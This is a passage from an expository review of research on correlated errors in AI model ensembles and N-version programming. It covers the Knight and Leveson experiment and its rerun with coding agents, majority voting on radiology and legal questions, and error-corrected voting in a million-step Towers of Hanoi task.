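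None of the four routers came close to a perfect router. A simple classifier that read the text of each question scored 90.6% on held-out questions, against 90.1% for always using the best model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A more powerful version did slightly worse than the best model. A third router, which tried to name the best model for each question directly, fell further below the best model's score than a perfect router would have risen above it. For the fourth, Chen gave GPT-5-mini each question and a description of every model's strengths, and it chose the best overall model every time.

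Chen's explanation is that the wording of a question contains little information about which model will be right when strong models disagree. On multiple-choice tests, some of the apparent room for improvement may also come from lucky guesses, which no router could predict. But Chen trained routers only on this pool, where there was little to gain. On multiple-choice GPQA-Diamond, the gap between the best model and a perfect router was 15 points, and nobody yet knows how much of that gap a real router could close.

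### Which kinds of difference help

The obvious way to get different models is to use ones from different developers. Gorbett and colleagues tested this by having 15 open-weight models from five families judge whether a fixed set of claims was true. Their main comparison used probes instead of the models' written verdicts. Probes are simple classifiers that infer from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true.

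The average error correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. Yet the share of false claims that both models' probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of probe, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

Joint acceptance changed so little because about half of the shared acceptances would have happened even with independent errors, since both models were wrong fairly often. Lower correlation could reduce only the other half. The comparison was also partly unfair to mixed pairs, because two of the families had only one model each, and those less accurate models appeared only in mixed pairs. When Gorbett and colleagues left them out, the correlation still fell, but joint acceptance of false claims changed by one percentage point with one type of probe and not at all with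 the other. Joint acceptance rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of models matters far more than whether they come from different companies.

Kohli's panel shows a similar pattern. Same-family pairs had an error correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for other pairs, but the three most correlated pairs were all between models from different families. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Keeping only the best model from each family reduced the panel from nine models to seven and lowered its effective votes to 1.93.

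Differences between models help more when the models are about equally good. Chen formed all 455 possible trios from the 15-model pool and compared each trio's majority vote with its best member. On average, the vote scored 2 points below the best member on the easier tests and 10 points below it on a harder one, because weaker members outvoted a stronger one.

Chen then restricted the comparison to six models of similar accuracy. Three answers from different models now beat three answers from the best model by an average of 2.7 points, and did better in all 60 splits of the samples. The correlation between errors was 0.42 for different models and 0.80 for repeated answers from the best model. On MATH-500, where different models' errors overlapped more, the gain was 2.0 points and not statistically significant.

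Turkmen and colleagues prove that if models' errors were independent, the best ensemble of a given size would consist of the most accurate models. When errors are correlated, a slightly weaker model can contribute more than a stronger one that duplicates the others' answers. Their method starts with the most informative model and repeatedly adds the one whose answers provide the most information about the correct answer, given the answers of those already chosen. A combining rule picks the most probable answer given the pattern of votes. On medical questions, general knowledge and film reviews, the method beat choosing the most accurate models at the same number of calls. But it needs a set of questions with known answers to learn which models fail together.

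A designer can detect some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models accept both claims, they must share an error, whichever claim is true. After a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, this check caught between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted, depending on the dataset. It can't detect the error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent.

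### Choosing members by how their texts compress

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, describe a way to choose ensemble members without an answer key. They collected 50 responses from each of 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how differently the models write.

The measure relies on file compression. A compressor saves space by exploiting patterns, so if two texts share patterns, compressing them together takes much less space than compressing them separately. If C is the compressed size, the distance between texts x and y is

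(C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / the larger of C(x) and C(y).

Suppose one response compresses to 400 bytes, another to 500, and the two joined to 750. The distance is (750 − 400)/500, or 0.70. If they had more in common and compressed to 600 bytes together, the distance would be 0.40.

This raw distance also depends on how long the responses are and which characters they use. To remove that influence, Tieman and Markou randomly shuffle the bytes of every response, which preserves its length and characters but not their order, and recalculate the distance. For each prompt, they use the shuffled distances to predict the raw ones across all 703 pairs of models. The raw distance minus the predicted one is due to the order and structure of the text, and a pair's score is the average of this difference over the 100 prompts. A positive score means that the two models' texts are less alike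 than their length and characters would suggest.

The correction was essential because pairs with a larger raw distance shared slightly more wrong answers, while pairs with a higher corrected score shared fewer. The correlation between corrected score and shared wrong answers was modest, averaging −0.22 after controlling for accuracy and for differences in meaning, but it was negative on all ten benchmarks.

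Tieman and Markou rated the diversity of all 501,942 possible five-model ensembles on a scale from 1 (five identical models) to 5 (five completely different ones). They compared the 200 highest-rated ensembles with others of similar accuracy, using half of the questions to match accuracy and the other half to score the ensembles. Each ensemble answered by majority vote and gave no answer unless at least three models agreed. Per 100 questions, the diverse ensembles gave 11.4 wrong answers and 72.4 correct ones, while the matched ensembles gave 12.7 wrong and 71.6 correct.

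Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many subjects, was the only benchmark where the diverse groups gave fewer correct answers, 11.2 per 100 against 12.4. They also had their largest reduction in wrong answers there, from 47.0 to 42.7 per 100, and left 5.5 more questions per 100 unanswered. When hardly any member knows the answer, greater diversity mostly stops a majority from forming, which blocks some correct answers along with the wrong ones. Leaving this benchmark out lowers the average reduction from about 1.3 to 0.9 wrong answers per 100, still a reduction of about a tenth.

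Even the diverse groups gave fewer correct answers than their best member, which was right on 84.7% of questions. Per 100 questions, their majority vote gave fewer wrong answers than that member (11.4 against about 15), but it left about 16 unanswered. A fair test would let the best member leave as many questions unanswered.

The available groups also had little diversity. All but 200 of the half-million had a rating of 2.07 or less out of 5.

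Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) warned in *Artificial Hivemind* that ensembles may lack real diversity, because different models give similar answers even to open-ended requests. On a standard numerical measure of similarity in meaning, the average similarity between models was 71% to 82%. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) showed in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that much of this similarity comes from answering the same prompt. Between 20% and 32% of pairs of answers that express different ideas also pass 0.8, the threshold that Jiang and colleagues treat as a sign of convergence. The models' answers pass it two to three times as often, so some real similarity remains.

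However, that similarity does little to predict errors. Two models can describe time with different metaphors and still get the same physics question wrong. When Tieman and Markou chose ensembles for differences in meaning, wrong answers fell by only 0.3 to 0.5 per 100.

### Why models share errors

Overlapping training data may explain why models fail together, but the evidence is circumstantial. Jiang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from rival companies in China and the United States, used some of the same phrases word for word when describing a line of phone cases. They suggest that developers may share data sources or train on text that other models wrote, but say the causes remain unclear because companies keep the details private. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong,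 although the researchers know of no public link between the two. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, 15 models tended to miss the same estimates in the same direction, with a correlation of about 0.65 on the more robust measures. Learning from similar texts would produce that pattern, but the way the questions were built could also produce it.

Similar training methods may also contribute to shared errors. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rises with accuracy more steeply among models with extra training to follow instructions. Switching to a different architecture did not clearly make models' errors more diverse. In Kohli's test, asking the models to reason step by step raised the average error correlation from 0.39 to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%. The models also tended to make the same kind of mistake. On the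 items they all got wrong, about half of their mistakes were seeing a contradiction where the annotators saw none. This looks more like a common way of reading the task than missing knowledge.

Some questions have one wrong answer that is tempting to almost everyone. This could explain the 87% agreement among failing models in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* and the 60% that Kim and colleagues measured on Helm. But tempting options can't explain every joint failure, because joint failure became more common when Chen removed the options. Tieman and Markou also allowed for temptation by comparing each pair of models with how often the other 36 agreed on a wrong answer to the same question. Pairs that write alike still shared more errors than other pairs.

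The role of difficulty is harder to assess. Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions. Kohli measured difficulty by disagreement among the human annotators, which explained at most about a third of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent votes would have achieved. But a question that people find easy may be hard for every model. Eckhardt and Lee defined a hard input as one on which many programs fail, and under that definition, attributing shared failures to difficulty restates the overlap without explaining it.

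None of these comparisons isolates a cause. Goel and colleagues point out that doing so would require a way to make a model less similar to others without making it less capable, and that finding one is an open problem.

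## Redundant versions of the same program

Engineers have studied shared errors in conventional software since the 1970s. Unlike most tests of language models, their experiments can run each program on a million inputs in a reasonable time, so joint failures show up even when each program is almost always right.

In N-version programming, separate teams each write a version of a program from the same specification. The versions run in parallel on the same inputs, and a simple program called a voter passes on the majority output.

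This should stop mistakes that only one team makes, such as a forgotten case or a mistyped variable. Running three copies of one program usually wouldn't, because every copy contains the same mistake. Copies can help when a fault causes trouble only if the computer is in an unusual state. Littlewood and colleagues cite records from Tandem computers, which handled 82% of software failures by running two copies of the same software slightly out of step.

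Voting can't correct an error in the specification if every team implements it. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes a project in which three teams each wrote a version of a reactor shutdown program. The specification caused 12 of the 104 faults, but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. An ambiguous specification is less dangerous than a wrong one, since teams may read it differently. In another reactor project, gaps and ambiguities in the specification caused all seven faults, but five of those faults each appeared in only one of the three versions.

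### The missile-interception experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of part of a simple anti-missile system, all from the same specification. The program reads up to 100 radar points, checks 15 conditions (such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given size), and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment.

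All 27 versions then ran on the same million random inputs. A version failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a heavily tested reference program. One output is the launch decision, and the other 240 are intermediate results. A needless launch and a wrong intermediate value that didn't affect the launch decision therefore count equally as failures.

Six versions never failed, and the average version failed on about 700 inputs in a million. Knight and Leveson then worked out how often versions would fail together by chance. If version i fails with probability pᵢ, the probability that none fails on a given input is

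P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇).

The probability of exactly one failure, P₁, is the sum of the probabilities that only version 1 fails, that only version 2 fails, and so on. Two or more versions therefore fail with probability 1 − P₀ − P₁. With the measured failure rates, that comes to about 127 inputs in a million. The actual number was 1,255, and on two of those inputs eight versions failed. The excess is about 100 standard deviations, so chance can't explain it.

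Some versions failed together because the students who wrote them misunderstood the same thing. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which isn't true at limited precision. Three points lie on a line when the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, but other students tested for only one of the two. This mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

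Supporters of N-version programming, mainly Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and his former students, objected that the experiment used a short program written by students with little testing and no strict development method. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed out that their versions had failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments, wherever the critics had published failure rates. Inexperience also didn't seem to explain the shared failures. One participant with more than ten years of professional programming experience made faults that caused the same failures as the faults of a student at the other university who had no such experience.

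The critics also said that their own teams had produced very few identical faults. Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults doesn't measure how often versions fail together. Many of the faults behind the joint failures in their experiment looked unrelated and sat in different parts of the programs. A NASA-led group later tested 20 programs, written with a method close to the critics' own, and also rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently.

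It is less clear whether better testing would have removed the shared faults. Knight and Leveson cite a study in which extensive testing tended to miss the faults that caused joint failures. But *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* reports seven shared faults among 20 programs, and only two were hard to find. Both came from ambiguities in the specification.

Bishop raised a different objection, that the task itself makes joint failures unusually likely. Much of its logic has the form "true if any of these conditions is true", so a mistake in one condition shows only when all the others are false. Suppose two versions get a condition wrong independently, with probabilities a and b, and the other conditions are all false with probability q. The versions visibly fail with probabilities aq and bq. If those failures were independent, both versions would fail together with probability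 abq², but the actual probability is abq, which is 1/q times as high. If q is 10%, joint failures are ten times as common as expected, even though the mistakes themselves are independent.

Bishop estimated that this effect could multiply joint failures by ten or a hundred in the interceptor task, so it might account for much of the excess. It can't fully explain why programs fail together, because the NASA programs did too, and they did mostly arithmetic, which hides few errors in this way. Knight and Leveson had limited their conclusion to the one program they tested.

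### Three ordinary versions or one good one

Voting can be worthwhile even when failures are far from independent. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, calculated the failure rate of every possible trio of Knight and Leveson's versions. The average trio failed on about 37 inputs in a million, 19 times fewer than the 698 for the average single version. If the versions had failed independently, the average trio would have failed on only about one in a million.

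Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, argued that several ordinary versions are more reliable than one good version, even though their failures are correlated, and are cost-effective in the long run. If voting among three ordinary versions cuts failures by a factor of 19, putting the same effort into one version gives better reliability only if it cuts failures by more than that. Hatton thought even the best methods of the time did not achieve this.

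Six of the 27 versions never failed, and a developer who could identify one of them wouldn't need voting. But the acceptance test couldn't identify them, because a version that fails on 700 inputs in a million has about an 87% chance of passing 200 random tests. When nobody can tell which version is best, it is fairer to compare voting with the average version than with the best one.

Hatton also expected the advantage of voting to grow as software became more reliable. Littlewood and colleagues checked this by removing the worst of Knight and Leveson's versions one at a time, to imitate a better development process. At first, single versions failed 19 times as often as trios. As versions were removed, that ratio fell to 7, then rose unevenly to as much as 92, which broadly supports Hatton. The NASA programs showed roughly the opposite. Where the programs were most reliable, trios failed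 only about half as often as single versions, while in a much harder setting trios failed 1/64 as often. A gain measured on mediocre versions may therefore not hold for good ones.

According to *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009), the computer scientist Lui Sha concluded in 2001 that a developer with a fixed budget should almost always spend it all on one version of a program. His argument is somewhat weaker now that an AI agent can write another version very cheaply.

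### AI agents as the programmers

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the missile-interception experiment with AI agents in place of students. They used 23 models across five agent systems (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode). Each model wrote the program once each in Pascal, Python and Rust, from the original specification and 15 worked examples. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. Most of the other 21 produced no usable program or crashed at once, and only four ran and gave a wrong answer.

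The table compares the two experiments. Each ran its versions on a million random inputs.

| | Students | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures of a single version | 698 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more versions failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | 127 | 115 |
| Average failures of a trio that votes | 37 | 131 |

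The agents' programs were better on average than the students', but voting cut their failures only by a factor of 3, compared with 19 for the students' programs. As a result, the agents' trios had more failures than the students' trios.

The reason is a single widespread fault. The published counts imply that 18 of the agents' 48 versions failed on the same 419 inputs, and that 16 of those 18 failed on no others. By Bishop's count, no fault appeared in more than 4 of the students' 27 versions. When at least two versions in a trio have the agents' common fault, the vote fails on all 419 inputs. This happens in 31% of trios, compared with 37.5% of single versions, so voting in threes offers little protection against the fault. Because fewer than half of the versions have it, larger groups would fail less often, but the vote would still fail in about 27% of groups of five.

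Most of the gain from voting came from neutralising one very bad version, which failed 10,469 times. It accounts for 218 of the average 387 failures per version. Without it, single versions would average about 173 failures and trios about 123, a reduction of less than a third. Ron and colleagues conclude that voting among agents' programs is useful in practice. It clearly protects against an unusually bad version, but it did much less to correct the mistake that many agents made.

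The common fault is a geometry error. Two of the 15 conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The answer depends on the smallest circle that contains the points, but many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three. If the points lie almost on a line, that circle is very large, even though a circle whose diameter is the distance between the outer two would contain them all.

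Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation fits two other conditions, where the specification leaves open how to measure an angle and the choice matters in borderline cases. The circle fault looks more like a mistake about geometry, and a clearer specification might or might not have prevented it.

Changing the programming language or the agent system made little difference. Among pairs of faulty versions in different languages, 55% failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with about 63% for pairs in the same language. The figure was also 55% for pairs from different agent systems, compared with 65% for pairs from the same system. Ron and colleagues didn't separate the effect of the model from that of the agent system around it.

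The choice of agent mattered more than mixing agents. All 11 Codex versions that passed the acceptance tests then ran without failure, so voting could not have improved on them. This is partly hindsight, since nobody could have known from the acceptance tests that these versions would not fail. Each combination of model and language also produced only one program, and a second attempt might have turned out differently.

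Failure counts also depend on the test inputs. *Impact of input distribution on faults experienced* (2026) describes a rerun of some of these programs with the radar points bunched together instead of spread evenly. Three of them failed up to 3.9 times as often. A fault that looks negligible in random testing can matter a great deal if real inputs cluster where it causes failures.

### A wider test on 224 problems

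An experiment with one specification may reveal more about that specification than about AI. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used 224 programming-contest problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. Twelve models wrote programs for each problem in five languages, with three prompt styles and five attempts per combination. The researchers discarded the programs that failed any of three basic tests, which were about two fifths of the total, and ran the rest on a much larger set of tests.

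They then simulated majority votes among three or five programs and measured how much of the possible benefit the votes achieved. Suppose program i fails Fᵢ of a problem's T tests. They treat Fᵢ/T as its chance of failing any one test and calculate P, the chance that a majority would pass one test if the programs failed independently. The chance that the majority passes every test is then Pᵀ. Subtracting the share of individual programs that pass every test gives the gain that independence would allow. Their measure, called redundancy effectiveness, is

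total gain from actual voting / total gain that independence would allow,

with both totals taken over many groups of programs.

For example, three programs might each fail one of ten tests. If their failures were independent, the majority would pass any given test with probability 97.2%, and all ten with probability 0.972¹⁰, or about 75%. The vote fails whenever two of the programs fail the same test. If that happens in 68 of 100 such groups of three, the vote succeeds in 32 instead of the expected 75, so the effectiveness is 32/75, or 0.43.

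Across all problems, effectiveness was 0.43 with three programs and 0.44 with five. The share of failures that voting removed was smaller, at about a sixth with three programs and a quarter with five. A single program failed at least one test 12% of the time, compared with 10% for a vote of three and 9% for a vote of five. If the programs had failed independently, voting would have reduced the failure rate to about 7% with three and 5% with five, working back from the rounded figures.

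The calculation assumes that every test of a problem is equally hard. As Eckhardt and Lee showed, differences in difficulty are enough to make programs fail together, so part of the shortfall may come from hard tests rather than from models making the same mistake. Nogueira and colleagues also found that failures overlapped even more on edge cases, such as the largest allowed input.

Mixing models helped far more than mixing languages or prompts:

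| What the three programs had in common | Effectiveness if shared | Effectiveness if mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 |

With five programs from one model, effectiveness fell to 0.24. But single-model groups still passed every test more often than mixed groups (94% versus 91% with five programs). Strong models had more programs left after the basic tests, so they supplied more of the single-model groups. A group with good enough programs can be the better choice even if it gains little from voting.

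The best mixed pair of models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, reached 97% when their programs voted together, while GPT-OSS alone reached 98%. The study left out the largest frontier models, and contest problems are shorter and more precisely specified than most real software, so both figures could be different with those models or on real software.

Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs to find out why they failed. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying flaw. They relied on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignored how the values were arranged on it. Of the 254 programs that ran out of time on large inputs, 209 came from four models, and the strongest models never made that mistake.

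## Majority voting

When separately written programs vote, the voter only has to check which outputs match. Language models can word the same answer in many ways, so unless the questions are multiple-choice, the designer must first decide when two answers count as the same. The designer must also choose a rule for turning votes into one answer, and that rule determines which errors the vote can remove.

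### Voting rules

Plurality voting returns the answer with the most votes, while majority voting requires an answer to get more than half. If five models split 2–1–1–1, plurality voting returns the answer with two votes. Majority voting returns no answer, so the system needs a fallback, such as passing the case to a person. Plurality voting can therefore return the correct answer even when most members are wrong, as long as their wrong answers differ enough that the correct one gets the most votes. Majority voting doesn't make those corrections, but it also blocks a wrong answer that only two of the five models give. If most members give the same wrong answer, both rules return it.

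With three members, majority and plurality voting differ only when all three choose different options, and plurality voting then needs a tie-break. Wind and colleagues chose the option that came first alphabetically, so a dangerous option could win with a single vote.

Weighted voting gives more accurate members more influence. If there are two possible answers and errors are independent, the best weight for a member with accuracy p is ln(p / (1 − p)). A member that is right 95% of the time gets a weight of 2.94. Two members that are right 80% of the time get 1.39 each, or 2.77 together, so they can't outvote it. If the best member is right only 90% of the time, its weight falls to 2.20 and the other two can outvote it.

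Weighting can keep weak members from outvoting a strong one, but setting the weights requires test questions with known answers. The formula also assumes that members err independently, so it gives too much influence to near-duplicates that make the same mistakes. Weights based on accuracy may be wrong for severe errors, and there are usually too few severe errors to base the weights on them instead.

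The same rules work on repeated answers from one model, which can differ because language models normally choose each word partly at random. This method, called self-consistency, removes occasional slips but not misconceptions that the model repeats in most runs.

### Votes on 200 radiology questions

Wind and colleagues counted high-risk errors on RadSaFE-200, a radiology test of 200 written questions with four or five options each. A radiologist labelled 289 of the 865 options high-risk and gave 85 options the stricter label "unsafe", meaning that the option itself supports an unsafe diagnosis or recommendation.

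One question describes a newborn with an underdeveloped right lung and an abnormal vessel on the chest X-ray. The correct answer is scimitar syndrome, a rare defect of the veins that drain the lung. Two of the wrong options are high-risk because they would lead to different treatment. The third names an overlapping condition and is harmless because it would not change the treatment.

Wind and colleagues chose four ensembles of three models each before the analysis. They tested each ensemble with no evidence, with passages retrieved from the online reference Radiopaedia, and with a short explanation by the radiologist, who knew the answer, plus one distracting sentence. The table shows each ensemble's high-risk errors on 200 questions, with those of its best member in brackets.

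| Ensemble | No evidence | Retrieved passages | Written explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three mid-sized models from different developers | 9 (10) | 11 (11) | 4 (3) |
| Three large models from different developers | 15 (11) | 10 (10) | 6 (2) |
| Three sizes of Qwen, from one developer | 16 (16) | 13 (11) | 5 (3) |
| Mixed sizes and developers | 19 (15) | 10 (10) | 6 (3) |
| Average of all 34 models tested | 24 | 19 | 7 |

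Every vote beat the 34-model average, but that average includes some very small models. The vote made fewer high-risk errors than its own best member in one of the twelve comparisons, the same number in four and more in seven. On average, it made 1.6 more per 200 questions.

The differences are small, and the largest is only four questions, too few to rule out chance. The twelve comparisons also reuse the same questions and some of the same models, so they are not independent. The stricter "unsafe" label leaves almost nothing to compare, because no ensemble chose more than two unsafe options in any condition. All 34 models were ones that anyone can download and run, so the results may not hold for the strongest commercial models.

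When given no evidence, all three members of an ensemble chose the same wrong option on 5.9% of questions on average, or about 12 of the 200, compared with 13 when given retrieved passages. Voting doesn't add these errors, because each member would have made them alone, though Wind and colleagues describe them as a new failure mode that ensembles introduce.

Voting does add errors when the other members outvote a better one. When given no evidence, DeepSeek-R1, one of the three large models, made 11 high-risk errors, while its ensemble made 15. So on at least four questions, the vote replaced a less harmful answer from DeepSeek-R1 with a high-risk one.

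A larger panel would not have solved the problem, because many models made the same dangerous mistakes. When given no evidence, more than half of the 34 models chose a high-risk option on each of 15 questions, and 33 models did so on one of them. Those 15 questions account for about 46% of all high-risk errors in that condition. A vote of all 34 models would probably choose a dangerous option on most of them, while Gemma-4-31B, a mid-sized model from Google, made only 10 high-risk errors on the whole test. Choosing members whose texts compress differently, as Tieman and Markou did, might help a little, but a large share of the severe errors on this test were common misconceptions, which voting reinforces.

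The severity labels are uncertain too. A second radiologist, who had not seen the original labels, marked 69% of the options as high-risk, compared with 33% in the original. With the second set of labels, most wrong answers would count as high-risk, so the comparison would be close to one of overall accuracy. The votes were also less accurate than their best members, by about 0.9 percentage points on average.

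### Voting compared with better evidence

The next table shows the average number of high-risk errors per 200 questions across the four ensembles. The best and worst members are those with the fewest and most high-risk errors in each condition.

| Condition | Worst member | Average member | Vote | Best member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 22.3 | 16.9 | 14.8 | 13.0 |
| Retrieved passages | 16.8 | 13.2 | 11.0 | 10.5 |
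| Written explanation | 7.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 2.8 |

When the models received no evidence, voting removed about 2 of the average member's 17 high-risk errors. The written explanation alone removed more than 11, and adding voting made almost no difference. When Wind and colleagues also gave all 34 models the explanation without the distracting sentence, high-risk errors fell from an average of 24 to about 5, and every model improved.

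That is an ideal condition, since a clinic can't supply an explanation written by someone who already knows the answer. Retrieved passages are the realistic comparison, and they removed about 4 errors. Retrieval and voting together removed about 6, which suggests that the two methods fix partly different mistakes, although the counts are too small to be sure. On two questions, 22 of the 34 models still chose a high-risk option even when given the correct explanation.

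### When nobody knows which model is best

One argument for voting is that the best member is known only in hindsight. Wind and colleagues picked the best member from the test results, separately for each measure and condition, so some of its lead is luck. Among the three mid-sized models, Gemma made the fewest high-risk errors when given no evidence but the most when given either kind.

The radiology results support this reply. Voting produced fewer high-risk errors than the worst member in all twelve comparisons. It averaged 10.3 per 200 questions, compared with 11.8 for a member picked at random. A buyer who doesn't know which model makes the fewest high-risk errors can use voting to protect against choosing a worse one, but has to pay to run three models.

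Most buyers can run some test before choosing a model. Suppose a buyer tests each ensemble's members with no evidence, picks the most accurate one, and then uses it with retrieved passages and with the written explanation. Across the four ensembles and those two conditions, the chosen models make 64 high-risk errors, the majority votes make 65, and the best members in hindsight make 53. Most of the best member's advantage over voting therefore disappears when the buyer has to choose beforehand, even though this buyer could, unrealistically, test on the same questions.

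*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* gives a less favorable result for voting. Its 15-model vote got 257 of the 305 multiple-choice questions right, while the best member, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 276. Gemini's lead over every other single model was statistically significant. But the vote still beat 11 of the 15 models and scored almost 10 percentage points above their average.

The benchmark also has 737 questions with written answers, which a buyer could have used to choose a model. GPT-5.4 scored highest for correctness on those, and it got 262 of the multiple-choice questions right, five more than the vote. Choosing a model by a separate test, even imperfectly, would therefore have done at least as well as polling all fifteen. The models varied widely in accuracy, but each had one full vote, including the weakest, which was right only 58% of the time.

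At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and the paper concludes from this that the group "knows" the answer but that voting can't recover it. Lucky guesses could produce that figure. If fifteen models each guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time. A better voting rule might recover some of the missing answers, but this figure doesn't show how many.

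Two of the ten hardest questions also depended on a government resolution that the models had not received and that voting could not supply. The legal test doesn't grade errors by severity, so it can't show whether the vote's mistakes would have done more or less harm than Gemini's.

### Repeated answers from one model

Wind and colleagues also tested self-consistency with eight models, comparing a single answer to each question with a vote over multiple answers, usually 20. High-risk errors per 200 questions fell from 18.8 to 18.2 when the models were given no evidence, and from 14.8 to 13.8 when they were given retrieved passages. They stayed at 5.6 when the models were given the written explanation.

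Voting had little room to improve on the single answers in this comparison. The researchers produced each single answer by setting the model to choose the most probable word every time. When a model replies with only a letter, as several of them may have done, that setting already gives the answer that a vote over many random samples would usually select. The errors were also stable across samples. When the models had no evidence, nearly all the samples (typically at least 18 or 19 of 20) agreed on about three quarters of the high-risk errors that survived the vote.

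Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured more directly what repetition can and can't remove. They split a model's error into bias, which is how far its average answer is from the right one, and variance, which is how much its answers scatter around that average:

error = bias² + variance.

Researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, to each question in the science test GPQA. Each answer included a probability for every option, and they averaged these probabilities over groups of up to 32 answers. Averaging E answers divided the variance by about E and left the bias unchanged, as theory predicts.

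Suppose a model's error on some question is 0.20, made up of 0.04 from bias and 0.16 from variance. Averaging 4 answers lowers the error to 0.08, and averaging 16 lowers it to 0.05, but no number of answers can lower it below the 0.04 from bias. Voting has a sharper effect than averaging because it selects only the most common answer. After enough votes, even a slight tendency toward one option decides the result.

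Hägele and colleagues also found that, for all the frontier models and tasks they measured, variance caused a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Repetition may therefore help more on long agent tasks than on radiology questions with one-letter answers. But averaging whole attempts is impractical in the real world, because an agent often can't undo an action and try again. If an agent is about to delete files, for example, the vote has to take place before it acts.

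### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) held a vote before every move in the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that gets 99% of moves right would make its first mistake after about 100 moves on average.

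The system used a fresh call to GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, for each vote. The prompt contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the resulting position. The system kept sampling answers until one led every other by k votes.

To derive the error rate, suppose that each sample is right with probability p and that all wrong samples give the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. If the right answer wins after j wrong votes, it has j + k votes, and any particular sequence of this kind has probability p^(j+k) × (1 − p)^j. Swapping every right vote for a wrong one gives a matching sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability (1 − p)^(j+k) × p^j. The first probability is (p / (1 − p))^k times the second, whatever j is. The odds that the right answer wins are therefore (p / (1 − p))^k to 1, and

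error rate = 1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))^k).

With p = 0.99 and k = 3, the odds of a correct vote are 99³ to 1, so the vote is wrong about once in 970,300 steps. An ordinary majority of three samples would be wrong about once in 3,400 steps, or around 300 times over the whole puzzle. The lead rule makes far fewer errors because it takes more votes whenever the samples disagree. At 99% accuracy, it still needs only 3.06 votes per step on average.

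At this error rate, a million steps would still produce about 1.1 mistakes on average, leaving roughly a one-in-three chance of a perfect run. Raising k to 4 lifts that chance to about 99%. Using a more accurate model also raises it. When GPT-4.1-mini gave short answers, it was wrong only about once in a thousand steps. At that rate and k = 3, the formula gives about a 0.1% chance of any mistake in the whole task. Meyerson and colleagues ran the puzzle with k = 3, and the system solved it without an error.

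The method needs small steps because two samples count as agreeing only if they match exactly. If each answer covered 100 moves instead of one, a model with 99% accuracy per move would get the whole answer right only 37% of the time. With 500 moves, it would be right less than 1% of the time, and samples would almost never match. The designer also has to be able to check steps beforehand to estimate p and choose k. Meyerson and colleagues could do this because the puzzle has a known solution. They also gave the model the strategy, and working out a strategy is the hard part of many real tasks.

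The formula also assumes that mistakes are independent and equally likely at every step. If accuracy is 99.9% on most steps but only 90% on one step in a thousand, average accuracy barely changes, but with k = 3 the expected number of mistakes over the puzzle rises from about 0.001 to 1.4. If the model is right only 40% of the time on some step and always makes the same mistake otherwise, the vote on that step is wrong 77% of the time with k = 3, and raising k to 10 increases this to 98%.

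Meyerson and colleagues found that some steps had unusually high error rates for no apparent reason. One step took 18 rounds of voting. Answers longer than about 700 tokens (word fragments) were wrong around 10% of the time. When the researchers counted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones, the first two votes were both wrong on far more steps than the one or two expected if errors were independent. Discarding answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, and sampling again, removed some of these shared errors.

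All the votes came from one model, so the result supports using repetition and small steps but doesn't show whether diversity helps. A second model could help on a step where the first keeps making the same mistake. Meyerson and colleagues suggest using a wider range of models, or rewording the prompt between samples, but their million-step run used neither.

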